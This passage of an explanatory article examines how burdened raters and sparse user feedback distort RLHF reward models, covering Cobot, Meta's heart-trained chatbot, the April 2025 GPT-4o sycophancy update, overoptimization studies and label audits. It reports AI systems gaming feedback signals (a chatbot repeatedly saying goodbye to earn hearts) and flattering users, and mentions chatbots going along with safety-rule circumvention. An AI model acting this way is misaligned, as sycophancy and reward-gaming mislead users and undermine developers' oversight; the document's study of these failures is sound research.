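Repeating pairs adds cost because someone has to answer them again. Ghafouri and colleagues recommend repeating 5% to 8% of each rater's items, with at least 20 other items in between. In their example, 500 repeats would add $250 to a $5,000 project. They suggest 15 to 20 repeats per rater, but this is too few to judge most individuals' consistency. A rater whose true consistency is 75% could easily score anywhere from 55% to 95% on 20 repeats. Even all 500 repeats together would be too few to detect a modest decline in consistency over a session.

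## Products in use: who answers when answering is optional

Unlike most paid raters, chatbot users can ignore a request for feedback or close the page, so burden tends to show up first as missing answers. Silence is hard to interpret, because people may not answer when they are busy, bored or satisfied.

### Cobot's falling reward

An early example is Cobot, a program in LambdaMOO, a text-based online world where people chatted in virtual rooms. Cobot spent most of its time in the busy Living Room. From May to October 2000, it learned from users' feedback how to join in, as Isbell, Shelton and colleagues describe in *Cobot*. Every few minutes it chose one of nine actions, such as introducing two people, bringing up sports or starting a "roll call", a local word game. Anyone could type a command to reward or punish it. Hugging or spanking Cobot also counted as feedback, but carried less weight.

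Cobot took 63,123 actions in five months and received feedback on 3,171 of them, or 5%. The feedback came from 254 people, of whom 218 gave it 20 times or fewer and only 15 gave it 50 times or more. One person, "User M", gave feedback on 594 actions, nearly a fifth of the total that received any.

Average reward normally rises when this kind of learning works, but Cobot's fell. The total amount of reward and punishment also fell, so users weren't simply becoming more critical. Isbell and colleagues suggest that the novelty wore off for some people, while others got the behavior they wanted and saw no need to keep rewarding it. As evidence of satisfaction, they point to two dedicated trainers, User M and User S. Cobot learned to choose roll calls 99% of the time for User M and social commentary 38% of the time for User S, who preferred it, yet both users gave less feedback over time.

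User M's example shows that feedback can decline while learning succeeds, but it doesn't show that User M was satisfied. Someone bored with roll calls might also stop responding. The researchers could have tested this by occasionally having Cobot go back to random actions. A satisfied User M would probably have started punishing it again, while one who had stopped paying attention would not.

Silence can also mislead the learning algorithm. Suppose User M rewards every roll call in May but only one in ten in October, despite liking them just as much. If the algorithm counts silence as a reward of zero, the average reward for a roll call drops from 1 to 0.1, close to that of an action nobody cares about.

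Isbell and colleagues switched from measuring success by average reward to checking whether what Cobot had learned about each person matched that person's rewards. They also gave each user a separate model and combined the models of whoever was in the room, which kept User M from deciding how Cobot behaved toward everyone else.

Isbell, Kearns and colleagues (2006, *Cobot in LambdaMOO*) also tried to limit the burden by restricting how often Cobot could speak and letting users silence it for a while, though some people still complained about spam. They wanted Cobot to learn quickly from fewer than 700 training examples a month, because they expected people to lose interest if their feedback had no visible effect. But if satisfied users do stop responding, faster learning will make them stop sooner.

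### How rarely people click

Response rates in current products are often lower than Cobot's. *Reading Between the Lines* (Nam, Salawa and Chandra, 2025) studied 372 Google developers who used a coding assistant with thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons. *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (Han, Chen and colleagues, 2025) describes training with the hearts that users of Meta's AI chatbot can add by holding down on a message. By contrast, *Advancing Clinical Genomic Analysis with a Skill-Centred Agent* (2026) describes a trial whose 11 participants were told to give feedback after each completed analysis.

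| System | Kind of feedback | How often people gave it |
|---|---|---|
| Cobot | Reward or punishment | 5% of actions |
| Google's coding assistant | Thumbs up or down | 0.6% of turns, 2% of conversations |
| Meta's AI chatbot | Heart | 0.1% of messages |
| Genomics assistant | Requested feedback | 96 submissions for 111 conversations |

The Google developers gave about 200 ratings in nine weeks, roughly one for every two people. Nam and colleagues attribute the low number to a lack of motivation to interrupt work, which is plausible, although they didn't ask the developers. The participants in the genomics trial had agreed to help with a study and may have felt obliged to respond, like people who answer a researcher's phone prompts several times a day. Their high response rate is therefore weak evidence of how often customers would respond.

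People also respond less when answering takes more effort. *Crowdsourcing Predictors of Behavioral Outcomes* (Bongard, Hines and colleagues, 2012) describes a volunteer website about household electricity. Of its 58 registered users, 46 answered at least one question, but only 33 entered how much electricity they used, which meant finding a bill. The researchers think this effort was the most likely reason fewer people entered their usage. People who looked for their bills may also have been unusually keen to save energy, so the households that entered their usage could differ from those that didn't.

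Longer questionnaires may over-represent heavy users. *Beyond Benchmarks* (2026) reports that 81% of the people who finished a survey about AI chat assistants were daily users, compared with 29% of those who completed only part of it. The two groups did not differ significantly in their satisfaction with ChatGPT, but only 20 of the people who stopped early had rated it, too few to rule out a moderate difference.

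### How 80% can look like 44%

If dissatisfied users are more likely to respond than satisfied ones, ratings can make a chatbot look worse than it is. Suppose a chatbot gives 800 good replies and 200 bad ones. Users rate 2% of the good replies and 10% of the bad ones, and every rating is accurate. The developer receives 16 positive ratings and 20 negative ones, so only 44% of the ratings are positive even though 80% of the replies were good.

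With a million replies and 36,000 ratings, the share of positive ratings would still be 44%. The problem can't be detected from the counts alone, because a much worse chatbot, with 444 good replies and 556 bad ones, would also receive 16 positive and 20 negative ratings if users rated 3.6% of each.

Changes over time can mislead too. If satisfied users get used to the rating buttons and respond half as often, the share of positive ratings falls from 44% to 29% even though the replies are as good as before. Comparing two versions of the chatbot in the same week is safer, provided users respond to both at the same rates. An improvement from 800 good replies to 900 would then raise the positive share from 44% to 64%, which exaggerates the gain but correctly shows an improvement.

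In *Correcting Selection Bias in Sparse User Feedback*, Morandi and Viswanathan (2026) simulated the problem on a larger scale. They took about 10,000 chatbot replies that GPT-4 had already scored and counted 62% of them as good. Their simulated users responded at different rates depending on the topic, and within a topic they were up to ten times as likely to leave a rating when the reply was bad as when it was good. Only 26% of the resulting ratings were positive.

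Giving each topic its proper weight raised the estimate to between 36% and 38%. Weighting couldn't correct the remaining error because, even within a topic, dissatisfied users were more likely to respond. For any topic, the developer knows how many ratings came in and how many were positive, but not the share of good replies or the rates at which satisfied and dissatisfied users respond. Many combinations of those three values fit the same counts.

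Morandi and Viswanathan got closer by adding rough assumptions about the response rates, including that people rate bad replies about two and a half times as often as good ones. Their estimate was 55%, with a plausible range of 38% to 72%. But in a simulation where users were equally likely to rate good and bad replies, the corrected estimate was off by 12.5 percentage points, while the uncorrected average was off by only 2.5. A developer therefore needs some evidence of how often users rate good and bad replies before applying the correction.

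A small random sample may be more useful. If careful raters judged 100 randomly chosen replies from the chatbot in the first example, their estimate would usually fall between 72% and 88%. That estimate would be less precise than an average of 36,000 volunteered ratings, but much closer to the truth.

The people who choose to give feedback are sometimes mostly happy. *Who's in Charge?* (2026) reports that 76% of thumbs ratings for Anthropic's Claude were positive in October 2024 and 73% in November, and cautions that the raters were self-selected. An assistant that satisfies people 95% of the time would get about 75% positive ratings if dissatisfied users were about six times as likely to rate it, and so would one that satisfies people 60% of the time if satisfied users were twice as likely to rate it.

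### Training a model to earn hearts

Meta's researchers used hearts as a training signal as well as a measure of quality. Han and colleagues gave each message a label of 1 if it received a heart and 0 if it did not, then trained a reward model to predict the label. This treats silence as a lack of approval, although most people who like a message don't add a heart. If people add hearts only to messages they like, the reward model is learning

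P(heart) = P(user likes the message) × P(user adds a heart, given that they like it)

A message can score well because people like it more or because it comes when they are more likely to react. Suppose people like half of all goodbyes and half of all other messages. If they add a heart to 0.4% of the goodbyes they like and 0.2% of the other messages they like, goodbyes will receive hearts at twice the rate of other messages, even though people like both equally often.

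Users tended to give hearts at the end of conversations, and messages containing "bye" were twice as likely as average to receive one. When Han and colleagues trained a chatbot partly on predictions of which messages would get hearts, it began to say goodbye too often. The share of its messages containing "bye" rose from 0.7% to 2.8% in the version that gave hearts the most weight, and it sometimes said goodbye repeatedly to people who were still talking. It also asked about half as many follow-up questions.

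In a live test with at least a million prompts for each version, the most heavily trained chatbot received 28% more hearts than the original. At a base rate of 0.1%, that is about 1,280 hearts per million messages instead of 1,000. Its score from a separate reward model for helpfulness fell by 16%. A milder version received 9.7% more hearts, and its helpfulness score fell by 4%. It produced no obvious string of goodbyes.

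Hearts still contain useful information. New users who gave more of them were more likely to keep using the chatbot, and across ten earlier versions the average predicted score had a correlation of 0.95 with the number of hearts people gave. But that correlation shows only that the reward model can predict hearts, not how many of the extra hearts came from better replies rather than better-timed goodbyes.

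### The flattering GPT-4o update

In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then a main model in ChatGPT, that made it noticeably sycophantic. The model flattered people, validated their doubts and encouraged impulsive actions. OpenAI dates the release to April 25 and began withdrawing the update three days later. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the update added thumbs-up and thumbs-down data as an extra reward signal, along with changes to memory and fresher data.

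OpenAI believes that the changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. It also says that user feedback "can sometimes favor more agreeable responses", which probably made the problem worse. If users like agreeable replies, as OpenAI suggests, a chatbot trained on their ratings would become more agreeable even if everyone rated every reply.

The account doesn't discuss whether people who like flattery are more likely to click, and it gives no response rates. But a difference in who clicks could produce the same result. Suppose 700 of 1,000 users like a plain reply, 700 of 1,000 like a flattering one, and 5% of those who dislike either reply give it a thumbs-down. If 2% of those who like the plain reply give it a thumbs-up, and 4% of those who like the flattering one do, then 48% of the plain reply's ratings are positive, compared with 65% of the flattering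 one's. The flattering reply would appear more popular, even though equal numbers of users like each, because those who like it are more likely to click.

These explanations call for different remedies. Getting more users to respond would reduce the effect of selective response, but the data would still reflect users' taste for flattery. OpenAI's earlier account, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, adds that the company focused too much on short-term feedback in the update. Even if every user rated every reply immediately, the ratings could have this problem, because a person may enjoy a flattering reply today and regret following its advice next month.

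OpenAI's checks before release didn't prevent the mistake. Its automated evaluations generally looked good, and a small group of users who tried the update seemed to like it. Some expert testers felt the model's behavior was slightly off, but OpenAI released the update anyway, a decision it now calls wrong. The user trial relied partly on thumbs ratings and on choices between two replies shown side by side. If flattery raised the ratings used in training, it could have raised these ratings too.

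The trial also measured how much people used the chatbot, including people who never rate anything, so selective clicking is a less complete explanation. But OpenAI doesn't report the measures separately or say how much of the sycophancy came from the thumbs data. The episode is therefore better evidence that user feedback can mislead a company than that the burden of giving feedback was the reason.

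### What people type instead

People who never click a rating button may still tell a chatbot that it got something wrong, because they need a better answer. Nam and colleagues used a language model to classify the tone of the Google developers' messages. About 7% of turns were negative and 1% positive, which is more than 13 times as much feedback as the thumbs buttons collected. The model's labels matched human judgment in 75% of a small sample.

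*The Era of Real-World Human Interaction* (2025) found praise in only 1.25% of users' typed messages and explained that people often leave once they are satisfied. Their silence is much like User M's, except that a chatbot user who leaves may instead have given up.

Estimates of how often people give feedback this way depend heavily on what counts as feedback. *WildReward* (2026) examined follow-up messages in WildChat, a large collection of real chatbot conversations, and found that about 82% expressed no feedback and 17% were negative. But Liu, Zhang and Choi (2025), in *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues*, labeled 34 WildChat conversations by hand and found feedback in the first follow-up of 30. They counted rephrased requests and requests for missing information as negative feedback, which may explain much of the difference. Someone who asks for more detail may be unhappy with the first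 answer or may have become more interested.

The praise that people do type can also be a poor training signal. Liu, Zhang and Choi found that some users of Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare models, praised a chatbot for going along with attempts to get around its safety rules. Training on praise would reward this behavior. The researchers therefore used complaints to improve replies instead, and the resulting model did better on short questions but not on longer, more complex ones.

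Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend (2026), in *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect*, are more optimistic. They had two models revise replies that real users had complained about, with and without access to the complaint. The larger model fixed 89% of the problems with the complaint and 70% without it, while the smaller one fixed 53% and 26%. They argue that earlier work underestimated such feedback because the AI judges often missed the improvement. When only the revision based on the complaint had fixed the problem, the judge preferred that revision 34% of the time for the larger model and 54% for the smaller one.

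These figures depend on another AI judge's decisions about whether a revision fixed the problem, and those decisions agreed only weakly with a human check on the real conversations (a kappa of 0.24). Still, a complaint plausibly helps a model fix the reply it refers to. A developer can't tell from it how common the problem is, because people who met the same problem and left without complaining are missing from the data.

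### Approving what a coding agent does

Coding agents often ask permission before they change a file or run a command. These requests are harder to ignore than a thumbs rating because the agent may not continue until the user answers. Users burdened by them are therefore more likely to approve carelessly than to stay silent, and may click "approve" out of habit after seeing hundreds of harmless requests.

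A high approval rate can't show whether this is happening. Suppose an agent makes 1,000 requests, of which 950 are sound. A user who reads them all and makes no mistakes approves 95%. Someone who reads half and approves the rest unread approves 97.5%, including 25 bad requests. A careful user of a better agent that makes 975 sound requests would also approve 97.5%, without letting through any bad ones.

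An experienced programmer can recognize a familiar command at a glance, so a fast approval isn't proof of carelessness. A company could learn more by occasionally inserting clearly wrong but harmless requests and counting how many users refuse them. It would need to do this before training a model on the approvals.

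## What burdened labels do to a reward model

A careless approval or comparison affects the final system only if a developer trains on it. In RLHF, burden matters to the extent that it changes the reward model's scores.

In the earlier examples, a fresh and attentive rater values reply A one point more than reply B and picks it 73% of the time. Training a reward model runs this calculation backward. It starts from p, the share of labels that favor A, and with enough labels arrives at

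score of A − score of B = log(p / (1 − p))

where log is the natural logarithm. A share of 73% gives A a lead of one point, which is correct. The table shows the lead that the same formula gives after each kind of burden has changed the labels.

| Effect | Example | Lead of A in the reward model | Can it put a worse reply ahead? |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | A fresh, attentive rater | 1.00 | No |
| Noisier choice | The scale halves | 0.50 | Not if it affects all pairs equally |
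| Shortcut | One answer in five goes to the longer reply, B | 0.34 | Yes |
| Follow-up avoidance | Choosing A brings half a point of extra work | 0.50 | Yes |
| Selective nonresponse | People who prefer B answer twice as often | 0.31 | Yes |
| Changed standard | Tired raters have come to dislike length | −0.50 | Yes |

More labels of the same kind would make the reward model more certain of these leads without changing them. That is good enough when a lead is too small but in the right direction, as it always is with evenly spread noise. With the other effects, the reward model can become more certain of a lead in the wrong direction.

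### Noise costs labels

If the scale halves, three replies worth 2, 1 and 0 points get scores of 1, 0.5 and 0. The order stays the same, so a developer who keeps the highest-scoring reply will keep the same one. In reinforcement learning, halving the penalty for drifting from the original model would cancel the shrinkage exactly. A developer who sets that penalty by trial and error might make this correction without knowing it.

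Rater fatigue mainly increases the number of labels a developer needs. The statistical information one label gives about the gap between two replies is scale² × p(1 − p). For a one-point gap, this is 0.197 when the rater is fresh and 0.059 when the scale has halved, so the developer would need about 3.3 labels from a tired rater to learn as much as from one fresh label. The figure is four for near-ties and 1.2 for pairs three points apart.

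Half the normal scale is a drastic assumption for a short session. The effect of education declined slightly over 30 comparisons of presidential candidates, and if noise caused that decline, about 18% more labels would make up for it. A full working day could require more extra labels than that.

### When noise becomes bias

Noise in the labels is easy to correct only when it is spread evenly. Suppose raters compare small talk in the morning and medical answers in the afternoon, when they are tired. If the scale of the reward scores halves in the afternoon, a two-point gap between medical answers shrinks to one point, while a two-point gap in small talk stays the same.

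This can reverse the order of some replies. Suppose raters value accuracy at 1.5 points and friendliness at one. Pairs that differ in accuracy are mostly medical, and pairs that differ in friendliness are mostly small talk. The reward model would learn a value of 0.75 points for accuracy and one for friendliness. It would then score a friendly reply with an error above an accurate but cold one, although the raters prefer the accurate one at every hour of the day.

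More afternoon labels would only confirm the 0.75. Mixing the topics throughout the day would help, because both values would then shrink by about the same proportion. Kaufmann, Ball and colleagues also warn in *On the Challenges and Practices of Reinforcement Learning from Real Human Feedback* that a fixed order of queries could systematically lower the quality of labels on later items. A developer who has already collected the labels could instead estimate a separate scale for each hour, if the data include the time of each answer. This would restore the size of the scores but not the lost information.

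### Shortcuts become rewards

If raters pick the longer reply without comparing in 20% of their answers and compare properly in the rest, they will choose the longer of two equally good replies 60% of the time. The reward model then scores the longer reply log(0.6/0.4), or 0.41 points, higher, however many labels the developer collects. A longer reply can be half a point worse than a shorter one and still get the same score.

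The shortcut also limits how far a short reply's score can exceed a longer one's. Raters who compare properly 80% of the time will choose the short reply at most 80% of the time, so its score can be at most log(0.8/0.2), or about 1.4 points, higher, even when the longer reply is dangerously wrong.

Raters who click the left-hand reply regardless of quality do less damage if the software randomizes positions, because the reward model isn't given the positions and can't learn to favor one. But if raters do this in 20% of their answers, even a perfect reply wins only 90% of the time, which limits its reward lead over the other reply to 2.2 points.

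Raters' preference for longer replies does seem to carry over to the final model. *AlpacaFarm* (2023) describes a system for testing training methods with simulated raters and compares them with human raters. Both tended to prefer longer replies. Replies averaged 278 characters before training on preferences and 570 when a reward model picked the best of 16, and reinforcement learning made them longer still. Longer answers can be more useful, so the raters may not have been taking a shortcut, but the reward model would learn to favor length either way.

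Follow-up avoidance has a similar result. If raters take half a point off a reply because they have to check its sources, the reward model deducts half a point from replies with sources. Users of the finished chatbot then get fewer sources, even though they never had to do that checking for the company.

Selective nonresponse changes the score difference by a fixed amount:

lead in the reward model = true lead + log(r(A) / r(B))

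Here r(A) and r(B) are the chances that someone who prefers A, or B, gives an answer. If people who prefer B are twice as likely to answer, A loses 0.69 points. But if people skip a pair because it is long or difficult, regardless of which reply they prefer, the two chances are equal and the logarithm is zero. The developer then has too few labels on difficult pairs and could solve this by collecting more.

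### A hypothesis about strained raters

*Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data*, by Elena Kopteva and Vitaliy Hlynianyi-Zhuk, proposes that raters under prolonged strain may start to prefer replies that immediately acknowledge feelings, validate them unconditionally and put off practical advice. The strain could come from upsetting prompts in the comparisons or carry over from other work, such as content moderation.

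This is a hypothesis without direct evidence. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk cite reports of psychological strain mainly among content moderators and people who label harmful material, and say that little is known about preference raters. Nobody has shown that strain changed preference labels in this way. Their contribution is to work out what would happen if it did:

1. A rater who is not under strain picks a validating reply over an equally good practical one 50% of the time. Under strain, the figure rises by 15 points to 65%.
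2. If 20% of the labels come from raters under strain, the recorded share is 0.8 × 50% + 0.2 × 65%, or 53%.
3. The reward model gives the validating reply a lead of log(0.53/0.47), or 0.12 points.
4. Reinforcement learning multiplies the odds of the validating reply by exp(0.12 / λ), where λ is the strength of the penalty for drifting from the original model. If λ is 0.1, the odds rise by a factor of about 3.3.

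A model that would otherwise write the two replies equally often would now write the validating one 77% of the time. A shift of three percentage points in the labels thus changes how often users see the validating reply by 27 points. Halving the penalty again would multiply the original odds by 11. By the same formula, the 0.41-point reward for length would multiply the odds of the longer reply by 58 when λ is 0.1.

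These figures show how training can magnify a small bias, but they don't measure the bias itself. The 20%, the 15 points and the penalty strength of 0.1 are all illustrative. The calculation assumes that the reward model reproduces the shift exactly and that training reaches its theoretical optimum. A real reward model has to fit many pairs at once, so it may learn less of the shift, and later training could dilute or override the shift.

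### Why 1,000 raters may count as 48

Raters often share an employer, a schedule, a set of instructions and the same upsetting prompts, so strain could push a whole team's labels in the same direction. Such effects would be less likely to average out than effects that varied from rater to rater in no consistent direction. A shared interface can also shift a team's labels, as in the experiment where models for detecting offensive language differed with the layout of the raters' screens.

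Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk illustrate the consequences with a standard formula from survey sampling. If N raters each give one label and work in teams of n, then

effective number of raters = N / (1 + (n − 1) × ρ)

where ρ measures how much raters on the same team resemble each other, from 0 for no more than strangers to 1 for identical. With 1,000 raters in teams of 200 and ρ at 0.1, the effective number is 48. Each team counts for fewer than ten independent raters, because averaging within a team can't remove what its members have in common. Enlarging the five teams would never raise the total above 50. Recruiting new teams would help more, as long as they worked under different conditions.

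The correlation makes the shift harder to detect, though its size in the example is still three points. With 1,000 independent labels, the recorded share would have a standard error of 1.6 points. With the equivalent of 48, the standard error would be 7.2 points, more than twice the shift the developer is looking for. Nobody has measured ρ among preference raters, so the true loss of precision could be much smaller.

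Developers usually check a reward model by testing how often it predicts labels they held back from training. This test can't detect a bias that both sets of labels share, and it can give a biased model the higher score. Suppose raters pick the longer reply just because it is longer in a fifth of their answers. When two replies are equally good, a reward model that has learned to favor length will predict the raters' choice 60% of the time, while one that correctly ignores length will predict it only 50% of the time, so the developer would pick the biased model.

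Agreement between raters can mislead in the same way. Two attentive raters who see no difference between two replies agree half the time by chance, while two who always pick the longer one agree every time. Checking each rater's consistency doesn't solve this either. Ghafouri and colleagues found that filtering out inconsistent raters shifted harm ratings, but they point out that someone who always reads "helpful" as "informative" will pass a consistency check. To find a shared bias, a developer needs to compare the ratings with judgments from outside the group, such as those of rested experts or raters who work under different conditions.

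### Training too hard against flawed scores

The harm from a reward model's errors also depends on how hard the developer trains against it. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) studied this in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, using a large reward model in place of people. They treated its scores as the truth and trained smaller reward models on its choices. They then optimized replies against the smaller models, either by reinforcement learning or by generating many replies and keeping the one with the highest score.

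At first, the true score rose along with the smaller model's score. Past a certain point, the true score fell while the smaller model's score kept rising, which is known as *overoptimization*. When the researchers kept the best of many replies, the true gain followed

gain = d × (α − β × d)

where d measures how far the replies have moved from those of the original model, and α and β depend on the reward model. The gain peaks when d reaches α/(2β). At twice that distance, the formula gives no gain at all.

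More labels led to higher true scores and less overoptimization. Even with noise-free labels, reward models trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons did barely better than chance. If labels from tired people carry 30% as much information as fresh ones, 6,000 of them would be equivalent to about 1,800 fresh labels, which could leave a small project with a nearly useless reward model.

Random noise may do much less harm in large projects. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, found that the best achievable gain grows roughly with the square root of the logarithm of the number of comparisons. They varied this number from 600 to 300,000, again using a large reward model in place of people. The pattern held when they added Bradley–Terry noise that changed 33.6% of the labels, though the fit was slightly looser. They suspect that noisy labels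 require larger samples before the pattern becomes clear.

By a rough calculation, if fatigue reduced 300,000 labels to the equivalent of 90,000, the achievable gain would fall by only about 5%. But the developer would also have to stop training earlier, because the useful amount of optimization depends on the amount of comparison data, as Aouad and colleagues show. Their noise was evenly spread and didn't include a preference for length or a dislike of extra work.

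Random errors and shared biases probably contribute to overoptimization in different ways. Gao and colleagues consider the case where a reward model's score equals the true value plus independent random error. If the true value and the error vary equally, a reply that scores two points above average is on average only one point better. High scores therefore overstate how good the replies are, but replies with higher scores are still better on average. Under their assumptions, this kind of error can't make the true score fall, so something else must be involved when it does. One possibility is a reward for length, since training could keep lengthening replies after the extra length had stopped being useful.

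Noisy labels seem to contribute to overoptimization. *AlpacaFarm* reports overoptimization when training on human labels and on simulated raters whose answers varied, but none with a single GPT-4 rater that answered more consistently. Overoptimization was strongest when the simulation included both randomly flipped labels and 13 different raters, but it also seemed to occur with flipped labels alone. With limited data, random errors probably cause the reward model to overrate some kinds of reply by chance, and training then steers the language model toward them.

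Training on the noisy simulated raters' labels also produced a worse model. People preferred its replies to those of a reference model 43% of the time, compared with 50% for the model trained on the consistent rater's labels and 44% for the model before any preference training. Noise may not account for the whole difference, because the consistent rater also agreed with people slightly more often. Training on human labels gave the best result, 55%, even though those labels varied too.

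One defense is to train several reward models and combine their scores, so that a reply can't score well because of one model's errors alone. *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (2023) reports that this still worked when 25% or 35% of the labels were wrong. It should help less when the labels share a bias, such as a preference for longer replies, because every model would learn it.

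### The trap in active learning

Active learning favors pairs that are hard to judge, and the pairs may get harder as the rater gets tired. If accuracy falls, the developer can't tell whether difficulty or fatigue is responsible, and so doesn't know whether easier pairs or a break would help.

The usual argument for asking about near-ties also weakens. An even match normally provides more than five times as much information as an easy pair with a three-point lead. If the scale halves on the even match but stays normal on the easy pair, the even match provides only 1.4 times as much. If the even match also takes twice as long to judge, the easy pair provides more information per minute.

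Noisy labels can also attract more queries. In the project where raters answered medical questions in the afternoon, a true lead of two points between medical answers shrank to one. The reward model predicts that raters will choose the better answer 73% of the time instead of 88%. A program that selects uncertain pairs would rate this pair as nearly twice as informative as it should. It would then send raters more medical questions, which they might have to answer when even more tired.

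Methods that train several reward models and select pairs on which their predictions differ are less exposed to this problem. With enough labels, the models should all predict 73%, so the program would select other pairs. A program that selects only pairs with predictions near 50% might keep selecting the same kind of pair indefinitely.

### What simulated teachers leave out

*B-Pref* (Lee, Smith and colleagues, 2021) made tests with simulated people more realistic by adding several kinds of imperfect teacher. Each teacher compares two short clips of a simulated robot learning a task, such as walking or pressing a button. The table compares the teachers' rules with what a burdened person might do.

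| Simulated teacher | Rule | What a burdened person might do |
|---|---|---|
| Noisy | Chooses by the Bradley–Terry formula with a constant scale | Become noisier during the session |
| Mistaken | Gives the wrong answer at random 10% of the time | Make more mistakes late in the session |
| Skipping | Skips a pair if both clips show poor behavior | Skip a pair that takes effort to judge |
| Undecided | Reports a tie if the clips are nearly equal | Report a tie to avoid deciding |
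| Shortsighted | Gives more weight to the end of each clip | Watch only part of each clip |

Two leading methods performed fairly well when teachers skipped pairs or reported ties, but often did poorly when teachers were noisy or mistaken. On a difficult task with a four-legged robot, skipping and reporting ties worked better than perfect answers to every question. This suggests that letting raters skip may do less harm than forcing them to guess. But the simulated teacher skipped only when neither clip was any good, so the developer lost little useful information. If a person skips every long clip, the reward model could learn nothing about what long clips contain.

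The mistaken teacher is useful for studying burden because giving the wrong answer 10% of the time produces the same labels as guessing 20% of the time, or as clicking the left-hand clip 20% of the time when positions are random. The poor results with this teacher therefore suggest that randomizing positions doesn't make careless clicking harmless. *Residual Reward Models* (2025) explains that mistakes can be worse than ordinary noise because noisy teachers err mainly on close pairs, while mistaken ones also get easy pairs wrong and so produce labels that no set of scores could explain.

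Lee and colleagues also tested methods of choosing queries. Selecting uncertain pairs led to better results than selecting at random, even with a teacher who reported more of those pairs as ties. This is evidence for active learning, but the trap described above could not arise because the teacher reported ties honestly and never tired of close pairs.

Li, Kethireddy and Das (2026), in *Evaluating Feature Dependent Noise in Preference-based Reinforcement Learning*, came closer to testing it by putting the errors on the pairs where the reward model's predictions were least certain. They trained simulated robots with RIME, a method designed to filter out wrong labels, and compared the results with those for errors spread evenly. The table shows the robots' average reward, where higher is better.

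| Task | Share of wrong labels | Errors spread evenly | Errors on uncertain pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two-legged walking | 10% | 848 | 918 |
| Two-legged walking | 30% | 363 | 498 |
| Cheetah-like running | 10% | 652 | 550 |
| Cheetah-like running | 30% | 473 | 182 |
| Four-legged walking | 10% | 575 | 460 |
| Four-legged walking | 30% | 313 | 195 |

Errors on uncertain pairs did more harm in two of the three tasks and less in the third. Results varied widely between the five runs of each test, so some of these differences could be due to chance. The simulation was also harsher than fatigue is likely to be, because the researchers reversed every label on the most uncertain pairs, whereas a tired person who guessed would still get about half of them right.

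Errors on close pairs may be fairly harmless when either choice is acceptable. In another test, Li and colleagues used a small AI model as the teacher for a pole-balancing task. The teacher gave the wrong answer 46% of the time, mostly on pairs of similar images, but the system still learned to balance the pole fairly well. When the same share of errors was spread evenly, the system failed completely. Whether uncertain pairs are a problem therefore depends partly on whether the two options are equally good or the reward model has missed an important difference between them.

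Filtering out suspicious labels is unlikely to correct shared bias. RIME keeps labels that fit the reward model's predictions and discards or reverses labels that strongly contradict them. If the reward model has already learned to favor long replies, such a filter would tend to keep the careless labels and remove careful ones that favor a short reply.

*Deployable Human Preference Alignment in Robotics* (2026) still uses these types of teacher, adapting them to feedback on one clip at a time. None of the B-Pref teachers simulates fatigue, learning which answers bring more work, or bad days that affect several raters at once. Kaufmann and colleagues add that simulated feedback also misses distraction and delay, and mention an earlier project in which one rater disrupted training by departing from the usual schedule.

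*Improving annotator selection in Active Learning* (2025) simulates fatigue by making annotators less accurate each time they pass a certain amount of work in a day. In one example, accuracy drops by 2% each time. That number is an assumption, because the sources reviewed for the study gave no measured value. The simulation can show how an algorithm would respond to such a decline, but not whether real annotators decline that much.

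Results with real people can be close to those with simulated teachers. *Video-Based Optimal Transport for Feedback-Efficient Offline Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) compares the same training method with both. The average score was 78.6 with simulated teachers and 75.5 with people. Most of the difference came from one walking task, where the score dropped from 108 to 91. The comparison doesn't separate errors caused by tiredness from other human errors, and judging short robot clips involves less reading than judging chatbot replies.

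A more useful simulation would start with the noisy teacher and lower its scale after every query, with larger drops after difficult ones. The scale would rise again after a break. Researchers could then compare methods by how much they learn before the teacher is worn out, instead of how much they learn from 1,000 queries. Until someone measures how quickly people tire, researchers would have to try a range of rates.

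### An audit of the labels

A developer can look for all five effects during ordinary labeling, but has to plan for it before collecting the data:

1. Log each rater's anonymous code, the order and time of every query, the position of the replies, any follow-up work and every skipped pair.
2. Randomize which reply appears on the left, and mix topics throughout the shift. If an algorithm chooses the queries, insert some randomly chosen pairs at random points. A fall in accuracy on these pairs can't be due to the algorithm's selecting harder ones.
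3. Repeat some pairs early and late in the session with the positions swapped, and include some that rested experts have already judged.
4. To test for follow-up avoidance, require extra work, such as a written reason, for a random half of the pairs, and tell raters in advance which half.

The simplest test is whether position affects which reply raters choose. If positions are random, attentive raters should choose the left-hand reply about half the time. If raters automatically click the left-hand reply in 20% of their answers, its share rises to 60%, and about 200 comparisons are enough to detect the difference. Detecting automatic clicks in 5% of answers takes about 3,100 comparisons. Both are small numbers for a large project, and the test requires no extra labels.

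Long runs of choosing the same side are another warning sign. Abdulmumin and colleagues counted runs of at least five identical labels. In preference labeling, when the two responses are placed in random order, an attentive rater would produce about three such runs per 100 comparisons by chance, so a company should investigate a rise in their number rather than a single run.

To separate noise from shortcuts, the developer can fit one formula to the labels from each hour:

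log-odds of choosing the left reply = s × (score of left − score of right) + b + c × (length of left − length of right)

The scores should come from the expert judgments or from a reward model trained on fresh labels. If s falls from hour to hour, choices are getting noisier. If b moves away from zero, raters are favoring one side. If c rises, they are giving more weight to length than they did when fresh. They could be using length as a shortcut, or their standards could have changed, and the expert judgments can help show whether the longer replies deserved to win. The formula can't detect a preference for length that raters had from the start, because the scores would already include it.

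Skipped pairs need a separate check. The developer can ask other raters to judge a random sample of them and compare the results with those for completed pairs on the same topics. If the skipped pairs differ only in being longer, the developer needs more labels on long pairs. If shorter replies win much more often among skipped pairs than among completed pairs, the completed labels overstate how much people like length.

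The same records would allow a first test of the hypothesis about strained raters. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk suggest using the share of recent prompts that were distressing, the length of the session and the gaps between answers as rough indicators of strain. They would consider the hypothesis weaker if preferences stayed stable over time after accounting for topic and for changes in the instructions and the model being rated. If preferences shifted after distressing material, a controlled experiment would still be needed to show that the material caused the shift. The experiment could randomly assign raters to distressing or neutral prompts, then give them all the same comparisons. It would first need ethical review because the distressing prompts could harm the raters.

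## Trials of lighter, easier and better-timed questions

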